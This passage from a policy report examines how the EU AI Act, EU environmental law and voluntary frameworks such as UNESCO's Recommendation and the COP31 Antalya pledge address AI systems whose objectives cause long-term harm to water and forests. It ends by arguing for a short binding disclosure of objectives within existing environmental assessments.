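The Commission can't close this gap alone. Article 7 lets it add new uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas, and only for risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Adding an area for natural resources would take a new law.

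Article 82 of the Act lets an authority order changes to a high-risk system that follows every rule but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest that the law protects. An authority could plausibly use this power to protect a river, but it has no such power over the logging schedule.

### What applies in late 2026

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to its recitals, the reasons for the delay were missing standards, national authorities that weren't ready, and the risk of much higher costs. The postponed duties include the assessment under Article 27.

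The duty to report serious incidents is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus's recitals don't postpone. But it covers high-risk systems, and the rules that define those are postponed, so in practice it probably won't apply to any system until December 2027. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models are an exception and already have to report serious incidents. The duty to record energy consumption has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027. The Act's binding environmental duties that are in effect today therefore mostly concern a model's electricity use.

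Systems already in use get more time. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, further units of the same type stay exempt unless the design changes significantly. The 2024 text sets August 2030 as the latest date for systems intended for public authorities. The exemption matters for long-term harm because planning software for water or forests can stay in service for many years.

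The Omnibus also softened the rules on monitoring systems after launch. The Commission was supposed to prescribe a template for providers' monitoring plans, but it will now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Providers of high-risk systems will still have to monitor them, but will have more freedom to decide how.

### Laws that apply with or without AI

EU environmental law partly fills this gap, because it applies whether a person or an automated system makes the decision. Under the directive on environmental impact assessment, a scheme that pumps at least 10 million cubic metres of groundwater a year needs a full study, and countries must decide whether smaller schemes need one. The study must cover long-term and cumulative effects. A second directive requires similar studies for many public plans, including plans for forestry and water management.

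The Water Framework Directive requires countries to control abstraction and keep it in balance with the rate at which groundwater refills. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that authorities must refuse a project that would worsen the condition of a body of water, unless a specific exemption applies. This is a hard constraint on the water program, even though nobody has written it into the software. An authority that measured the groundwater properly would eventually detect the decline of 10 centimetres a year and have to act.

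Forests get less protection from logging. The directive may require an impact assessment for turning a forest into farmland, but it doesn't list ordinary felling followed by replanting. The rules are stricter in protected nature areas. In 2016 Poland's environment minister approved almost tripling the timber harvest in part of the ancient Białowieża Forest. In November 2017 the Court of Justice threatened Poland with a fine of at least €100,000 a day, and the large-scale felling then stopped. In April 2018 the court ruled that Poland had broken EU law. The ruling would apply equally if a program had proposed the harvest.

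These laws examine a project or a plan, usually once, before approval, but not the software's objective. If the forestry company later raised its program's discount rate from 2% to 4%, the change could bring forward decades of felling, but it probably wouldn't count as a new project. Likewise, officials may have assessed the region's water plan years before they let a program set the monthly limits.

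### Assessments that question the objective

The most direct questions come from voluntary guidance. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) is a workbook for British civil servants from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Its template for a "stakeholder impact assessment" includes questions about how the project team defines the outcome that the system optimises for, whether this definition is fair, reasonable and widely acceptable, and whether the target variable or its proxy is a justifiable translation of the project's objective.

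The Austrian employment service, whose system counted 180 days of work in two years as long-term success, would have found these questions awkward. The water authority would find them just as awkward, because farmers might accept "demand met over the next 12 months" as a fair target, while people who fish in the river would not. The team carries out the assessment during design, after training, and repeatedly once the system is running, when it compares its expectations with what has happened. But a team could answer every question about the target without naming a time horizon. It also assesses its own project and chooses when to reassess it.

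UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The Recommendation calls on governments to introduce ethical impact assessments and to examine AI's direct and indirect effects on the environment. It goes beyond the EU's Act in one place, by advising against using AI if the environmental harm would be disproportionate. UNESCO has since published a questionnaire for such assessments, aimed mainly at public bodies that buy AI. The Recommendation is not binding, and governments face no penalty for ignoring it.

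*Algorithmic Sustainability* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, covers the kind of decision that the two invented programs make. It argues that the EU AI Act could apply to AI used in zoning and permits, but that the Act doesn't systematically include environmental effects when it classifies risks. It proposes a tiered environmental AI impact assessment, along with audits, published figures on resource use, and an enforceable way for people to challenge a decision and get a remedy. More critical decisions would face stricter requirements, which is sensible because a full assessment of every minor tool would waste time. But the framework is based on a review of 14 publications and has not been tested on a working system, so its costs are unknown.

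The newest alternative comes from COP31, the UN climate summit in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026. Signatories of the *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* promise action in four areas: cleaner power for AI, responsible design and purchasing, assessment of AI's environmental impact, and support for using AI against climate change. The text describes its objectives as "voluntary and non-prescriptive". Most of it concerns AI's own use of electricity, water and materials. The four areas don't include checking whether a system has the right objective, so a logging program that ran on wind power could fit the pledge.

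The pledge requires signatories other than governments to pick at least one commitment and invites all signatories to review progress together at each climate summit until 2030, according to The Rio Times' *Antalya Climate Summit Launches AI Pledge* (2026). The Korea Times' *COP31 AI pledge fails to lure US Big Tech* (2026) reports that the pledge had 90 endorsements at its launch, but that Alibaba was the only large technology company to endorse it. Soon after the summit, Discover Magazine's *A Global Pledge to Combat the Environmental Impact of AI Has Attracted Only 11 Countries* (2026) listed 11 governments, including Germany, Brazil and South Korea but not the United States or China. It quotes Evan Tachovsky of the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, who thinks the pledge is a step in the right direction but lacks ways to hold signatories accountable.

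| | Who must act | On what evidence | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and some deployers | Technical file, monitoring, incident reports | Fines, orders to change or withdraw a system |
| UNESCO's assessment | Nobody, unless a government adopts it | Answers to a questionnaire | None |
| Turing workbook | Nobody, though civil servants may use it | The team's answers, people's views, later results | None |
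| Tiered assessment (proposal) | Nobody yet | Documentation, audits, figures on resource use | Would be enforceable |
| COP31 pledge | Signatories, by choice | Results that signatories share | None |

### Do assessments change decisions?

No published study seems to have examined whether an impact assessment has ever led a public body to change an AI system's objective. Researchers could find out easily if agencies published the first draft of each objective beside the final one.

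Since 2023, a related law in New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. The study couldn't determine how many of the others had broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tool is covered. The EU AI Act may have a similar problem, since under the Omnibus, whether a system has a safety function depends on the purpose its provider states.

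The Białowieża case suggests that an environmental assessment has more effect when it is tied to a limit and a penalty. Polish officials had an assessment when they approved the extra logging, but the court found that assessment inadequate. The felling ended after the threat of a daily fine. One case can't show how often this happens, and a world-famous protected forest attracts far more attention than an ordinary plantation.

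### Whether the duty should be binding

The best argument for a binding duty is that people who will need groundwater in 2050 can't press anyone to act voluntarily today. Voluntary schemes also tend to attract companies with the least to change, and the list of those that stayed out of the COP31 pledge fits this pattern. Schön and colleagues therefore want environmental risk assessments to be a condition for releasing a model or deploying it at scale. They also want independent experts to verify the results, and a test that weighs social benefits against environmental harm.

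The main objection is cost. In the Omnibus, EU lawmakers say the existing Act is more burdensome than expected, even before its main duties have started. A five-person consultancy that writes forest plans can't hire a compliance department as a large company can. If the duty applied only to AI, such a firm might also return to an older planning method with the same objective and no assessment, which wouldn't help the forest.

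Another problem is that a large groundwater scheme already needs an impact assessment and a permit, so a separate AI assessment could make biologists repeat their work. The Omnibus lets the Commission relax the Act's requirements for some products where other laws protect health, safety and fundamental rights equally well. For an environmental duty, lawmakers would need a different test of equal protection. It would probably be simpler to add a few questions about the software to the assessments that environmental law already requires.

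A third worry is that people will fill in the forms and change nothing. This is a real risk because Article 27 requires deployers to send the authority a completed template, and US agencies have long written impact statements mainly for the courts. A provider could write that its program "supports sustainable forest management" and do nothing more.

Specific questions would make this harder. The forestry company could answer in one line that the program maximises timber income over 20 years at a discount rate of 4%, and counts nothing else. That answer would take little effort to write, and an ecologist or a local resident could dispute each part of it. As with predictions in environmental reviews, the company should also have to name a measurement and a date, such as the number of old trees left in 2036.

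Even this duty would only expose a bad objective. Correcting it would still require someone with the power to say no, such as the official who issues the pumping permits or a court that can enforce a limit. So a short binding disclosure within existing environmental law seems more useful than a long separate assessment of AI, at least until there is evidence that such assessments work. The Commission must consider by August 2028 whether Annex III needs new areas, which would be an obvious time to decide whether to add the use of natural resources.
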